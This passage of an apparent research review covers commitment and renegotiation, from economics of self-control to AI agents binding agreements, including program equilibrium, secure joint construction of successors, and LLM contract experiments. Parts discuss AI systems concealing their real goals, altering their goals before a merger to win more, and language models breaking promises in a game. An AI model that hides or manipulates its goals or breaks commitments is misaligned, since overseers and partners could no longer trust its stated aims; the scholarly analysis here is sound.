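The promise gives A just enough reason to study. Once the exam is over, the uncertainty about A's free time no longer serves a purpose. If A has studied, B expects to give up 7.4 hours, while A would be equally happy with 6.76 hours for certain. Before the results arrive, both would gain by agreeing on seven hours regardless of the results. But if A expects this offer, it won't study, because it would get the seven hours anyway.

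Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, show that this problem arises whenever an employer can offer new terms after a risk-averse worker has chosen how hard to work. No contract can then ensure that the worker always works hard. The worker has to slack off often enough that the employer hesitates to replace risky pay with a guaranteed sum.

In the exam example, B would lose by guaranteeing seven hours if A had not studied, because under the original promise B would then give up only 4.2 hours on average. If B can offer A a choice of new terms, it will leave an A that studied with the original risk only if the chance that A studied is about 69% or less. B therefore cannot use this promise to make sure that A studies.

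The difficulty is that effort can stay hidden even when both sides know each other's utilities. If they share a memory, B may be able to reward the effort itself. But more information can hurt when the parties can renegotiate. In *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, Dewatripont and Maskin identify conditions under which a firm's owner and manager gain by limiting what the owner can monitor.

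### One person at different times

A person who makes a plan and later reconsiders it can be seen as a series of selves, one for each day. Kocherlakota's *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996) adapts renegotiation-proofness to this case. Nozawa (2015), in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, works through several of Kocherlakota's examples, including one that fits someone on a diet.

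Suppose a person can eat at most one slice of cake a day. Each day's self gains 1 if it eats a slice and loses 2 if the next day's self eats one. It also cares about the gains and losses of later selves, though less the further away they are. If every self eats a slice, each gets −1, and if none does, each gets 0. But a self gets 1 if it eats a slice and no later self does, so every self would like to start the diet the next day.

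The person might try to prevent this with the rule that one slice ends the diet for good. Today's self would then abstain if it believed the threat. But if it ate the slice, tomorrow's self would face a daily balance of −1 and would prefer to restart the diet. Today's self knows this, so it doesn't believe the threat and eats the cake.

A rule to eat half as much each day as the day before works better. Under this rule, someone who has been abstaining keeps abstaining, while someone who lapses and eats a whole slice eats half a slice the next day, then a quarter, and so on.

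| Day after a lapse | Slices that day | Slices the next day | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |

Today's self gains nothing by lapsing, because the extra cake tomorrow cancels out the pleasure. Tomorrow's self gains nothing by restarting the diet immediately, because it expects a payoff of 0 either way.

Kocherlakota calls a plan *weakly reconsideration-proof* if no self can gain by deviating alone and the person's prospects are equally good after every possible history. If they were better after some histories than others, a self with worse prospects would switch to the better continuation. The plan is *strongly reconsideration-proof* if no other weakly reconsideration-proof plan offers better prospects. The halving rule meets both conditions.

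*Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) applies a related test to a planner who decides how much of an economy's output to save. Some plans lead to too little capital in the long run, even though no future planner would abandon them alone. These plans fail the test because all the distant planners would agree to switch to a plan with slightly more capital.

The halving rule is more fragile than the milder punishment in the exchange of favours. There, A gains 1 by withholding the favour to punish B. Tomorrow's self is indifferent between following the rule and restarting the diet, so even a slight preference for a clean start would lead it to forgive the lapse. It needs nobody else's consent to do so, and today's self will eat the cake if it expects to be forgiven.

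## Commitments built into an agent's design

The dieter's halving rule fails as soon as tomorrow's self decides to forgive a lapse. A designer could remove that choice by building the agreement into the agent. People can rarely do this to themselves, but a computer program does what its code specifies, and other programs can read that code. Several researchers have asked whether agreements built in this way could replace a court.

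### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B can each do the other one favour, and the giver again loses 1 while the receiver gains 3. This time they must decide at the same moment, and they will never meet again. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both refuse and get nothing, though each would have gained 2 if both had done the favour.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz has the players submit computer programs that choose for them. He uses John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose A submits a program that does the favour if B's program has exactly the same text as its own, and refuses otherwise. The table shows what B gets from different programs.

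| B's program | Does A's program do the favour? | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The same text as A's | Yes | 2 |
| Always refuse | No | 0 |
| Always do the favour | No | −1 |

B does best by submitting the same program as A, and A does best by submitting it if B has. Tennenholtz calls a set of programs a *program equilibrium* if no player can gain by being the only one to switch. The equilibrium needs neither a fine nor a second round. There is also no chance to renegotiate after a mismatch, because the programs act once and contain no instruction to reconsider.

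The method extends to other games and to more players. Each program lists every player's agreed action and the punishment if that player deviates. All the players submit the same text, and each program uses its player's number to find its part. If one player submits something else, the other programs hold that player to the lowest payoff they can impose. Tennenholtz proves that such programs let the players reach any payoffs available to them through independent choices, provided each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it to. This result is close to the folk theorem for repeated games, but it applies to a game played only once.

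If A's program compares texts literally, one extra space in B's program makes it refuse, even though the two programs would otherwise behave identically. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call equilibria that rely on such comparisons very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run the other player's program instead of comparing its text, so two programs that act the same get the same treatment.

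### Conditional promises that fit together

Promises that depend on each other can fail to determine what anyone should do. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Similarly, if A promises to do whatever B does and B promises to do the opposite of A, they cannot both keep their promises.

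Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each commitment depend on the other player's commitment, but not on the action that results from it. One of their examples is a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does, and if both hire one, they cooperate. However, a flexible lawyer takes advantage of a spouse who has no lawyer and cooperates anyway.

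Either spouse can also decline to hire a lawyer, in which case the other side's lawyer can't make its behaviour depend on what that spouse is about to do. Kalai and colleagues call such commitments *voluntary*. They prove that, for any two-player game with finitely many options, a suitable set of voluntary commitments can support every outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold it down to. This includes outcomes that depend on a shared random draw, which Tennenholtz's programs do not cover.

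Shared draws matter in another of their examples, in which two players each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if neither fights, both get nothing. When the players randomize separately, the most that both can expect is 3.125, when each fights with probability 5/8. If they toss a coin to decide who fights, each expects 5.

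The players can toss this coin without trusting each other. Each might attach a 0 or a 1 to its commitment, with player 1 fighting if the numbers match and player 2 fighting if they don't. As long as one of them picks at random, the chances are even whatever the other does. The loser gets nothing and would rather fight for 2, but its commitment has already taken effect. Alice and Bob had no such commitments when they tossed a coin for ten cakes, so the loser had a reason to back out.

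The theorem describes what commitments could achieve if players had them. Kalai and colleagues note that their devices are mathematical constructs and may not be natural in real life. Tennenholtz likewise assumes that players carry out the actions their programs select. If B can replace its program after A's has run, or ignore the result, B's commitment is only a promise. As with the folk theorem, many outcomes are possible. If both players submit programs that always refuse, neither can gain by switching, so being able to commit doesn't ensure cooperation.

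Reading code is also less useful when nobody can tell what the code will do. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that AI systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Researchers still cannot explain most of what a nematode worm does from a map of its 302 neurons. Two parties can check that they are running identical code without understanding it, but this helps only if both are willing to run the same code. The essay suggests that AI systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to read, because systems that others can trust would gain more from trade. In that case, early systems would be poor at making commitments and later ones would be much better.

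### Building a successor together

Even when code is readable, its owner may change it after the inspection. The researcher Wei Dai credits Tim Freeman with a proposed solution called *secure joint construction*. A and B agree on some code and watch together while a new agent is built to run it. They then shut down and give the new agent everything they own.

This differs from a contract because no party remains to break it. If Bob loses a coin toss over whose interests the successor will serve, he cannot renege later, and he and Alice cannot renegotiate the terms. They do have to make sure that neither has withheld anything. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises a similar difficulty about agents that make themselves readable. Checking that such an agent had not secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand would take a lot of resources.

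Ngo objected that joint construction works only when an agent's code contains an explicit utility function, which the builders can combine with another. If the agent is a neural network that nobody can interpret, A and B may be able to verify which network they are installing without knowing what it will do.

He also pointed out that an agent could gain by changing its goals before the merger. In his example, A claims that it gets very angry without cake and therefore deserves more. If this is a lie, A may find it worthwhile to turn itself into an agent that does get angry. Joint construction would then confirm the claim.

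When Alice and Bob's utility was the square root of their number of cakes, equal weights gave them five each, and doubling Alice's weight gave her eight. Alice can also get eight cakes from a successor that weights her and Bob equally, if she first changes herself to get twice as much utility from any amount of cake. Measured by her original utility function, her utility rises from 2.24 to 2.83. Bob can lose this way even if he knows Alice's current utilities perfectly, because he needs to know what they were before she had a reason to change them.

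Dai replied that the parties would have to base the merger on each side's original goals. They might work these out from records of how each AI was trained, and a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess at another's real goals even without them. Ngo doubted this, because an equally intelligent agent can put as much effort into hiding its goals as others put into discovering them. The agent's behavior when it was less capable may not help either, since a sincere change of goals looks much like better concealment. He added that if the parties could reliably identify each other's goals, they would not need joint construction to do it.

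Another reply was that AI systems might develop ways to let the other side inspect their internals if the other side does the same. Deception would then be possible but unattractive, since an agent that refused inspection would lose the deal. Inspection addresses the worry about lying better than the worry about Alice, who passes any inspection once she has changed her goals.

Dai worried that if utility maximizers can merge easily, other agents may feel pressure to become utility maximizers before they understand what they value. Ngo thought merging depends more on whether others can read an agent's goals than on whether it maximizes utility. Companies can merge partly because they come close to having one simple goal, shareholder value. Royal marriages could unite countries because everyone treated the royal family's interests as the country's. In both cases, merging was easier because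 the parties left most of their members' interests out of the agreement. Subagents whose interests are hard to state would have reason to fear that theirs would be left out too.

Joint construction also suits separate AI systems better than the parts of one agent. A subagent such as a wish for leisure cannot shut itself down and hand over its property, and it may have no way to inspect the mind that replaces the current one. The nearest equivalent is for a designer or a training process to rebuild the whole agent, and then the subagents have to rely on whoever controls the rebuilding.

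### Keeping a bargain without being bound

An agent might also keep its bargains because of how it makes decisions. Under *updateless decision theory*, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what situation it is in. Soares had this kind of theory in mind when he suggested that capable traders could stick to a plan without signing anything.

In the single exchange of favours described at the beginning, B would end up 1 better off by not returning A's favour. An updateless B ignores this and follows the policy that would have been best before A decided. If A can predict B perfectly, a policy of returning the favour gives B 2, while a policy of refusing gives it 0 because A never does the first favour. B therefore returns the favour without having to be forced.

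The argument depends on how well A predicts whether B will pay back. Suppose A pays only when it expects B to pay back, and this prediction is correct with probability *q*. Paying back is worth 2*q* to B, and refusing is worth 3(1 − *q*), since B then gains only when A wrongly trusts it.

| Chance that A predicts correctly | Value to B of a policy of paying back | Value to B of a policy of refusing |
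|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0 |

If A does no better than chance, even an updateless B should refuse. A has to be right at least 60% of the time for the bargain to hold.

Ngo objects in *Coalitional agency* that an agent's earlier selves usually can't predict well whether its later selves will keep a bargain. Suppose A is an agent today and B is the same agent after it has become much more intelligent. A may have little idea whether B will keep the bargain, so B's policy has hardly any influence on what A does, and B loses its reason to keep the bargain. The problem is worst for agents that change a lot.

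He hopes instead that agents will cultivate loyalty between their successive selves. He suggests that keeping one's word to oneself could be a *Schelling point*, a solution that many agents would settle on without negotiating because each expects the others to choose it. He adds that honouring old wishes often requires little sacrifice, since he has far more resources than his younger selves had and can easily give them much of what they wanted.

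Self-trust of this kind resembles a repeated exchange of favours, except that yesterday's self can't retaliate when today's self breaks a promise. Tomorrow's self has to retaliate instead, by treating the breach as a reason to stop keeping promises. But tomorrow's self could also treat it as a single mistake, as a dieter forgives a lapse.

Agents may also become updateless by themselves. According to Garrabrant, who rejects the independence axiom, this happens to any agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself, probably because an agent that foresees a temptation to break a useful bargain would rather remove the temptation now. Ngo summarizes the main advice of updateless decision theory as respecting one's past selves. But the theory extends this respect to past selves that never existed, which makes it harder to say which bargains an updateless agent should keep.

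### When both sides commit to too much

An agent's ability to bind itself can prevent agreement as well as secure it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs compete for a resource, and each can build a successor that will demand 60% of it. Each would back down if it saw that the other had committed first. But verifying a commitment takes time, so both may lock in their demands before either learns what the other has done. The successors would then demand 120% of the resource between them, and neither could give way.

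One part of a person, A, might adopt a fixed rule never to work on Sundays, while another part, B, adopts a rule to finish every report by Monday. Either rule could be part of a good deal, but together they guarantee a breach whenever a report can't be finished by Monday without working on Sunday. The stronger the rules are, the harder it is to escape this conflict.

To reduce this danger, the Center studies *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave everyone better off whatever strategies they began with. For example, the agents might agree to bargain as they otherwise would, but to settle any failure by simulating the conflict and accepting the result. They can do this without agreeing on what division would be fair. Suppose A and B each demand six of ten free evenings, and a real struggle would waste five and give the other five to a random winner.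 Each would expect 2.5 evenings from a real struggle but 5 from a simulated one.

Agents may still refuse. If conflict does less harm, each side can risk demanding more, so B will want assurance that agreeing to a simulation won't lead A to demand more. A and B may also prefer different improvements and end up bargaining over them. The Center reports that in 2024 DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which all parties would choose the same improvement, one that leaves each at least as well off as if it had given in completely. In the example, each would get at least four evenings. But the result assumes that the agents commit independently and can verify how the others would have responded to different commitments.

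The simulation's result has to bind the loser too. A safe Pareto improvement therefore still requires a commitment, though it makes other commitments less dangerous. Agents also have to adopt it early enough, because an agent that has already locked in a simpler commitment may be unable to switch.

### Contracts between learning agents

Three experiments have given artificial agents a way to make binding agreements. In each, a mechanism outside the agents enforced the agreements, and the agents could not tamper with it. The experiments therefore test whether agents find and accept good deals when enforcement is reliable and requires nothing from them.

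*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between the agents depending on what they do, and any other agent can veto it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract might transfer 1.5 units of reward from anyone who defects to the other player.

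| Player's action | Reward if the other cooperates | Reward if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, no contract | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate, with contract | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect, with contract | −1.5 | −2 |

The contract changes each player's best choice, whatever the other does, from defecting to cooperating. Both players gain by accepting it, since each gets −1 instead of −2.

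Christoffersen and colleagues prove that when selfish agents can observe everything and have a wide enough choice of contracts, they will always reach the highest possible total reward. But the agent that proposes the contract has all the bargaining power, so it keeps the entire gain and the others end up exactly as well off as if they had refused. The result can fail if more than one agent may propose, because an agent can use its own contract to improve its position before the next proposal.

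The experiments covered groups of two, four and eight agents on five games, with five training runs for each setup. In one game, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents neglect it. The contract lets the others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes. In another game, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 for each moment of delay, while each car loses only 1. The ambulance can pay the cars to let it through.

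In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at every group size. The more complicated games required training in two stages. Agents first played under randomly chosen contracts to learn what each contract was worth, then learned which contracts to propose or accept. In those games, agents with contracts almost always did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximize the total reward. The exception was a two-agent apple-harvesting game with enough apples that the agents barely interfered with each other.

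A single controller has to choose a combination of actions for all the agents, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of eight agents has five possible actions, there are 390,625 combinations. Separate subagents with contracts can therefore be easier to train than one merged maximizer, but this doesn't show that the maximizer would choose worse once trained.

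The training environment enforced the contracts by changing the agents' rewards directly. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that their setting has no concept of breaking a contract. An agent may defect, but it can't avoid the resulting loss of reward. A training process could enforce contracts between the parts of one AI system in a similar way if it controlled a separate reward for each part. The experiment gives no reason to think that the parts could arrange this for themselves. The researchers also designed the possible contracts by hand, which left the agents much less to decide about the terms.

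*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* tests agreements about actions instead of payments. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. The environment carries out the proposals if all the agents commit, and otherwise they all act freely.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with this method learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, for a total payoff of −2, the best possible. When they had no joint commitment, they learned to defect. These results are averages over ten training runs. The researchers also tried the contract method of Christoffersen and colleagues, which ended in mutual defection, and they attributed this to the lack of a specially chosen set of contracts. This suggests that that method's earlier success depended heavily on which contracts were available, although the researchers may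 not have tuned a rival method as carefully as its inventors did.

Another game closely resembles the exchange of favours. At each step, an agent can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. If the agents can commit only one step at a time, they never agree, because whoever gives would lose on that step. When they could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per step. In a game about contributing to a common fund, groups of up to ten agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals. Training in that game also penalized proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting freely.

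The environment again enforced the commitments, this time by taking away the agents' choice once they had all committed. The experiment shows that selfish agents can learn when to give up their freedom to act. It leaves open what would happen if an agent could take that freedom back after receiving its favour, as a subagent could if it still controlled its own behaviour.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had language models write their own agreements. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip. The players can promise to pay for each other's steps, but they can break these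 promises.

Six models from 2025 each played 80 boards against a copy of themselves. Without contracts, they broke 32% of their promises on average, though the rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate before the game about which squares they would pay for. The table shows how often both players finished on boards where each needed two chips from the other.

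| Contract | Enforcer | Both players finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 61% |
| Written as code | Software that transfers the chips automatically | 79% |
| Left in ordinary language | A language model that reads the negotiation and rules on each move | 46% |

Across all the boards, contracts written as code raised the players' joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum, but contracts in ordinary language left players worse off than no contract. Wyse and colleagues found the judge highly accurate, so bad rulings are unlikely to explain this loss.

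The problem seems to have been how the players treated the gaps in their contracts. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed help with four, so they had to make further deals during play. Players with ordinary-language contracts made only half as many of these deals as players with contracts in code. When they refused an offer, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with contracts in code. An incomplete contract can therefore do harm even when an enforcer applies it correctly, if the parties treat it as complete.

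Contracts also helped some players more than others. On boards where only one player needed help, contracts written as code raised the weaker player's average reward by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. A powerful subagent may likewise have little reason to sign a contract that mainly protects a weak one. When the players instead negotiated over points for reaching the goal, on 39% of these boards only one player received any points from the other.

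Two copies of one model are perhaps the closest of these cases to subagents, since they have the same abilities and habits. But they are separate players with separate chips, and neither could overrule the software or the judge. Most of the models also played each board only once under each type of contract, and the players had no later games in which to build trust or take revenge. The results show that reliable enforcement helps such agents if the terms are precise. To show that a composite agent can enforce its own deals, an experiment would have to give the players some power over the enforcer.

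## Evidence from people who try to bind their future selves

People can decide for themselves whether most of their own commitments still hold. Someone who resolves on Sunday to go running on Monday also decides on Monday whether the resolution still counts. A person's successive selves form a composite agent, which economists and psychologists have studied for decades.

### Plans that a person will not follow

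Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people who are free to reconsider a plan will keep to it, even if everything turns out as they expected. He distinguished two reasons for giving a future date more weight. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday or because it is soon. Only the second reason depends on how far away the date is, which changes every day, so the person may revise the plan as time passes.

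Strotz proved that people will always confirm their original plan only if they discount the future at a constant rate. Suppose someone has 12 units to consume over three days and counts the current day twice as heavily as any later day. If their utility is the logarithm of consumption, their best plan is to divide the units in proportion to these weights.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
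| Plan made on day 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Plan made on day 2 | – | 4 | 2 |
| Actual consumption | 6 | 4 | 2 |

On day 1, this person would give up as much as 0.34 units to guarantee an equal split of the rest. Strotz similarly gave up interest by having his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine. He called this strategy *precommitment*, which means removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it. The alternative is *consistent planning*, in which people choose the best plan among those they will actually follow.

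Strotz suspected that most people are born with a tendency to overvalue rewards that come soon. Psychologists now usually call this tendency *hyperbolic discounting*. A reward of size *A* after a delay *D* has a present value of *A*/(1 + *kD*), where a higher *k* means more impatience. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, give the example of choosing between $500 now and $1,000 in a year. With a *k* of 0.003 per day, the larger reward is worth $477 now, so the person takes the $500. The table shows how the same person values the two rewards when both are further away.

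| Days until the $500 is due | Value of the $500 | Value of $1,000 a year after that |
|---|---|---|
| 365 | $239 | $313 |
| 100 | $385 | $418 |
| 10 | $485 | $471 |
| 0 | $500 | $477 |

The person at first plans to wait for the $1,000, but switches to the $500 about 32 days before it is due. With a constant discount rate, the values of both rewards would grow by the same percentage each day, so the person's preference would never change.

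### A planner in charge of the doers

Strotz's theory explains why today's self wants to bind tomorrow's self, but not why anyone should side with today's self. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, imagine a man who always prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner time. If he shops at three, he can't decide which to buy just from knowing that his tastes change. He has a reason to bind himself only if he regards one of the two preferences as mistaken.

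Shefrin and Thaler divide a person into a *planner* and a series of *doers*, one for each period. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about that period. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all future income and spend everything. The planner cares about how well all the doers fare, and it can restrain them with rules or by changing what they enjoy, for instance through guilt. But guilt also makes whatever the doer still consumes less enjoyable.

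Suppose two doers have ten units to spend between them, and each doer's utility is the square root of what it spends. Assume that enough guilt to stop the first doer at five units also reduces its pleasure by a tenth.

| Method of control | First doer's utility | Second doer's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Guilt | 2.01 | 2.24 | 4.25 |
| A rule that allows five units each | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

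The rule works best here, but rules are often too crude for an uncertain world. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to the owner of a bank. An owner who decides on loans personally may interview each applicant, because interviews reveal things a form does not. After hiring an employee to make these decisions, the owner may switch to a fixed scoring formula, even if the employee is just as skilled, because the employee could be lazy or dishonest. Shefrin and Thaler see the same caution in students who turn down subsidized loans at 3% interest, even though they could put the money in a savings account at a profit. A rule against all borrowing makes these students forgo that profit, but it also keeps the doer from spending the loan.

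In this model, the planner is an enforcer inside the agent. Shefrin and Thaler describe the planner's tools but don't explain why the doers cannot take them away. They concede that people can defeat almost any external rule at some cost. An annuity, for example, does not restrain someone who can borrow freely.

### A rule with nobody to enforce it

The psychiatrist George Ainslie's account of the will has no planner. In a review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures (2002) describes his view of the will as a bargaining situation among interests that compete and partly cooperate over time. People keep a *personal rule*, such as never eating doughnuts, because they treat each choice as a sign of what they will do later. One doughnut makes no noticeable difference to a person's weight, but if eating it means the rule has failed, the person stands to lose the benefit of refusing all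 the later ones.

Hyperbolic discounting makes such a rule effective. Suppose the person who prefers $500 now to $1,000 in a year will face the same choice again in one year and in two. Stein and Madden calculate what the whole series is worth today.

| Choice | Value today of taking $500 | Value today of waiting for $1,000 | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $500.00 | $477.33 | −$22.67 |
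| In one year | $238.66 | $313.48 | $74.82 |
| In two years | $156.74 | $233.37 | $76.63 |
| All three | $895.40 | $1,024.18 | $128.78 |

Someone who had to make all three choices at once would wait every time, but someone who chooses separately will wait today only if doing so makes later patience more likely. Waiting today costs $22.67, and two later patient choices are together worth $151.45, so waiting today has to raise the chance of both by at least 15 percentage points.

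In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) propose a reason why one lapse should make another more likely. They argue that people are unsure how strong their will is and later remember what they did better than how tempted they felt, so they judge their willpower by their past behaviour.

In their model, a person decides each morning whether to try to resist a temptation. The following payoffs illustrate how it works.

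| What the person does | Payoff judged calmly |
|---|---|
| Gives in at once | 1 |
| Resists in the morning and gives in later | 2 |
| Resists all day | 5, less 1 for the craving |

In the morning, an immediate pleasure worth 1 feels like 2.5. The person therefore tries to resist only if they think there is at least a 25% chance that they are strong-willed. Later, the craving feels like 2.5 to a strong-willed person and 3.5 to a weak-willed one. Holding out for the rest of the day is worth an extra 3, so without further consequences only the strong-willed person would hold out.

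Now suppose that the same situation will arise tomorrow, and that tomorrow counts as much as today. If a weak-willed person gives in and remembers it, they will conclude that their will is weak, so tomorrow they won't try and will get 1 instead of 2. Holding out today feels like a loss of 0.5, so someone who starts out confident enough will hold out if they have at least a 50% chance of remembering a lapse. A weak-willed person can therefore keep a rule because they fear learning that they are weak.

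Unlike the dieter's halving rule, a rule of this kind can still work when people forgive their own lapses. Bénabou and Tirole point out that self-control based only on threats of future misbehaviour is open to renegotiation. In their model, a lapse teaches people something discouraging about themselves, which they still know after agreeing to start again.

However, the mechanism works only if people are uncertain about their own willpower, because otherwise they would learn nothing from a lapse. Subagents that know one another's utilities perfectly therefore could not use it, although they could still rely on the ordinary benefits of repeated cooperation.

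A lapse is weaker evidence about a person's willpower if an unusually hard day might have caused it, so people can also avoid learning from a lapse by finding an excuse. Rules without exceptions help by leaving less room for excuses, but they can become harmful. Bénabou and Tirole show that people who doubt their willpower may treat every small decision as a test and become misers or workaholics.

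Outside control can make it harder for people to develop the personal rules that would otherwise have replaced it. Children whose parents prevent every lapse never find out whether they could have resisted temptation on their own. In the model, outside control never makes people more willing to test their willpower later, and it makes some less willing.

### Experiments with bundled choices

Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001) that comes close to testing Ainslie's idea. The researchers first found two amounts for each participant between which the participant's preference reversed with delay. The participant preferred the smaller amount today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger amount when both were delayed by another ten days. The researchers then offered participants the immediate choice again, after telling them that it would recur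 in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days.

| What the researchers told participants | Participants who switched to waiting |
|---|---|
| They could choose freely each time | 33% |
| They could choose freely, but today's choice was the best sign of later ones | 46% |
| One choice would settle all five | 84% |

The 33% is the most important result for Ainslie's account, because these participants gave up money they could have had immediately, although nothing bound them to wait on later occasions. A planner could also have restrained them, but Shefrin and Thaler's model does not predict that merely mentioning future choices would help the planner. The increase from 33% to 46% was not statistically significant, so there is little evidence that the hint about later choices added anything. Far more people waited in the last group, which had, in effect, an outside enforcer. Personal rules may therefore be real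 but much weaker than binding commitments.

*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found four experiments on bundling, three of which reported that it made people more patient. Two experiments, one by Kirby and Guastello and one by Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, compared suggesting a link between choices with making one choice settle the whole series. In both, participants discounted the future less when researchers suggested a link, and less still when one choice settled the series.

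In earlier research on people, bundles usually contained more money than single rewards. People tend to be more patient about large sums, so their willingness to wait might have reflected the amount rather than the bundling. Stein and Madden addressed this in an online study of 252 adults by keeping the totals at $500 and $1,000, whether the money came in one, three or nine instalments. Participants were willing to wait longer when there were more instalments. The hyperbolic formula predicted their choices fairly well, but not closely enough for Stein and Madden to show that its errors were negligible. The money was hypothetical, and each choice fixed a whole series of payments, so the study supports the arithmetic behind personal rules but does not show that people follow such rules when they are free to break them.

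Bundling may matter most for habits whose harm comes later. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* found that bundling affected how cigarette smokers valued future losses more than how they valued future gains.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered 80 students a free rental of either an educational film or one that was fun but forgettable. Of those who expected to make only one choice, 57.5% took the fun film, compared with 80% of those who knew they would choose another film the following week.

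Khan and Dhar explain that people feel less guilty about indulging now because they expect to behave better next time. Someone who is sure they will choose the educational film next week, whatever they watch now, sees no reason to start this week. Another of their experiments found that people predicted more virtuous choices than they later made.

The result is compatible with Ainslie's mechanism, which requires people to believe that today's choice predicts later ones, but it shows that they don't always believe this. Kirby and Guastello had also selected people who were already torn between two amounts of money, while Khan and Dhar's students were choosing entertainment and may have seen little harm in a silly film. The role of guilt fits Shefrin and Thaler's model better. If guilt is how the planner restrains a doer, a promise to behave next week weakens the planner's control this week.

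### Paying to lose an option

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes pay to restrict themselves. Shefrin and Thaler mention Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for many years paid no interest but remained popular even though ordinary accounts paid more. Bénabou and Tirole cite field studies by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin and by Benartzi and Thaler as evidence that people want savings products with a built-in commitment.

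They also describe a study in which Wertenbroch (1998) compared regular versions of food, drink and tobacco products with versions lower in fat, calories, alcohol or tar. The regular versions came in smaller packages that sold at a premium, and shoppers responded less to discounts for buying more of them. This suggests that shoppers ration themselves by buying small amounts. But a small package is only a partial commitment, since anyone can go back for another.

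Strotz's model and the planner–doer model both predict that people who foresee a temptation will want to remove it, so demand for outside restraint fits them equally well. It also fits Ainslie's account if people doubt that their personal rules will hold. Cases where people restrain themselves with nothing to stop them from giving in are more informative. In a survey cited by Bénabou and Tirole, 37% of respondents set themselves a detailed budget, and 45% of these said their spending would otherwise rise a great deal. No one else enforced these budgets, though respondents may have overestimated how much the budgets helped.

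A study of New York taxi drivers found that many stopped work once they had earned a daily target. They may have set the target to resist the temptation to go home early on bad days. If so, an exhausted driver alone in a cab has only this personal rule to keep him working. Another economist who studied taxi drivers disputed the finding, so it is weak support for Ainslie's account of personal rules.

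People also commit themselves to pleasure. In experiments by Kivetz and Simonson (2002), about a quarter of participants chose a prize such as a massage or a gourmet meal over cash of equal or higher value. They said they would otherwise have spent the money on necessities like rent. When the prize was credit towards grocery bills, 92% took the cash. A simple planner–doer model, in which the planner restrains a doer that wants too much pleasure now, does not easily explain why people would commit to luxuries. Their choice fits Bénabou and Tirole's claim that personal rules can become too strict, so that people look for ways around them.

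Strotz found it puzzling that people do not commit themselves more often. He explained this by their uncertainty about what they will want and be able to do later. Suppose a locked savings account saves its owner 20 by preventing a wasteful purchase if there is no emergency, but costs them 100 if there is one and they need the money. The lock is worthwhile only if the chance of an emergency is below one in six. Refusing a commitment may therefore be sensible, and does not show that someone is unaware of their weakness. Shefrin and Thaler add that outside enforcement can be expensive, partly because it is hard to define which exceptions are legitimate. Contracts between firms have gaps for much the same reason.

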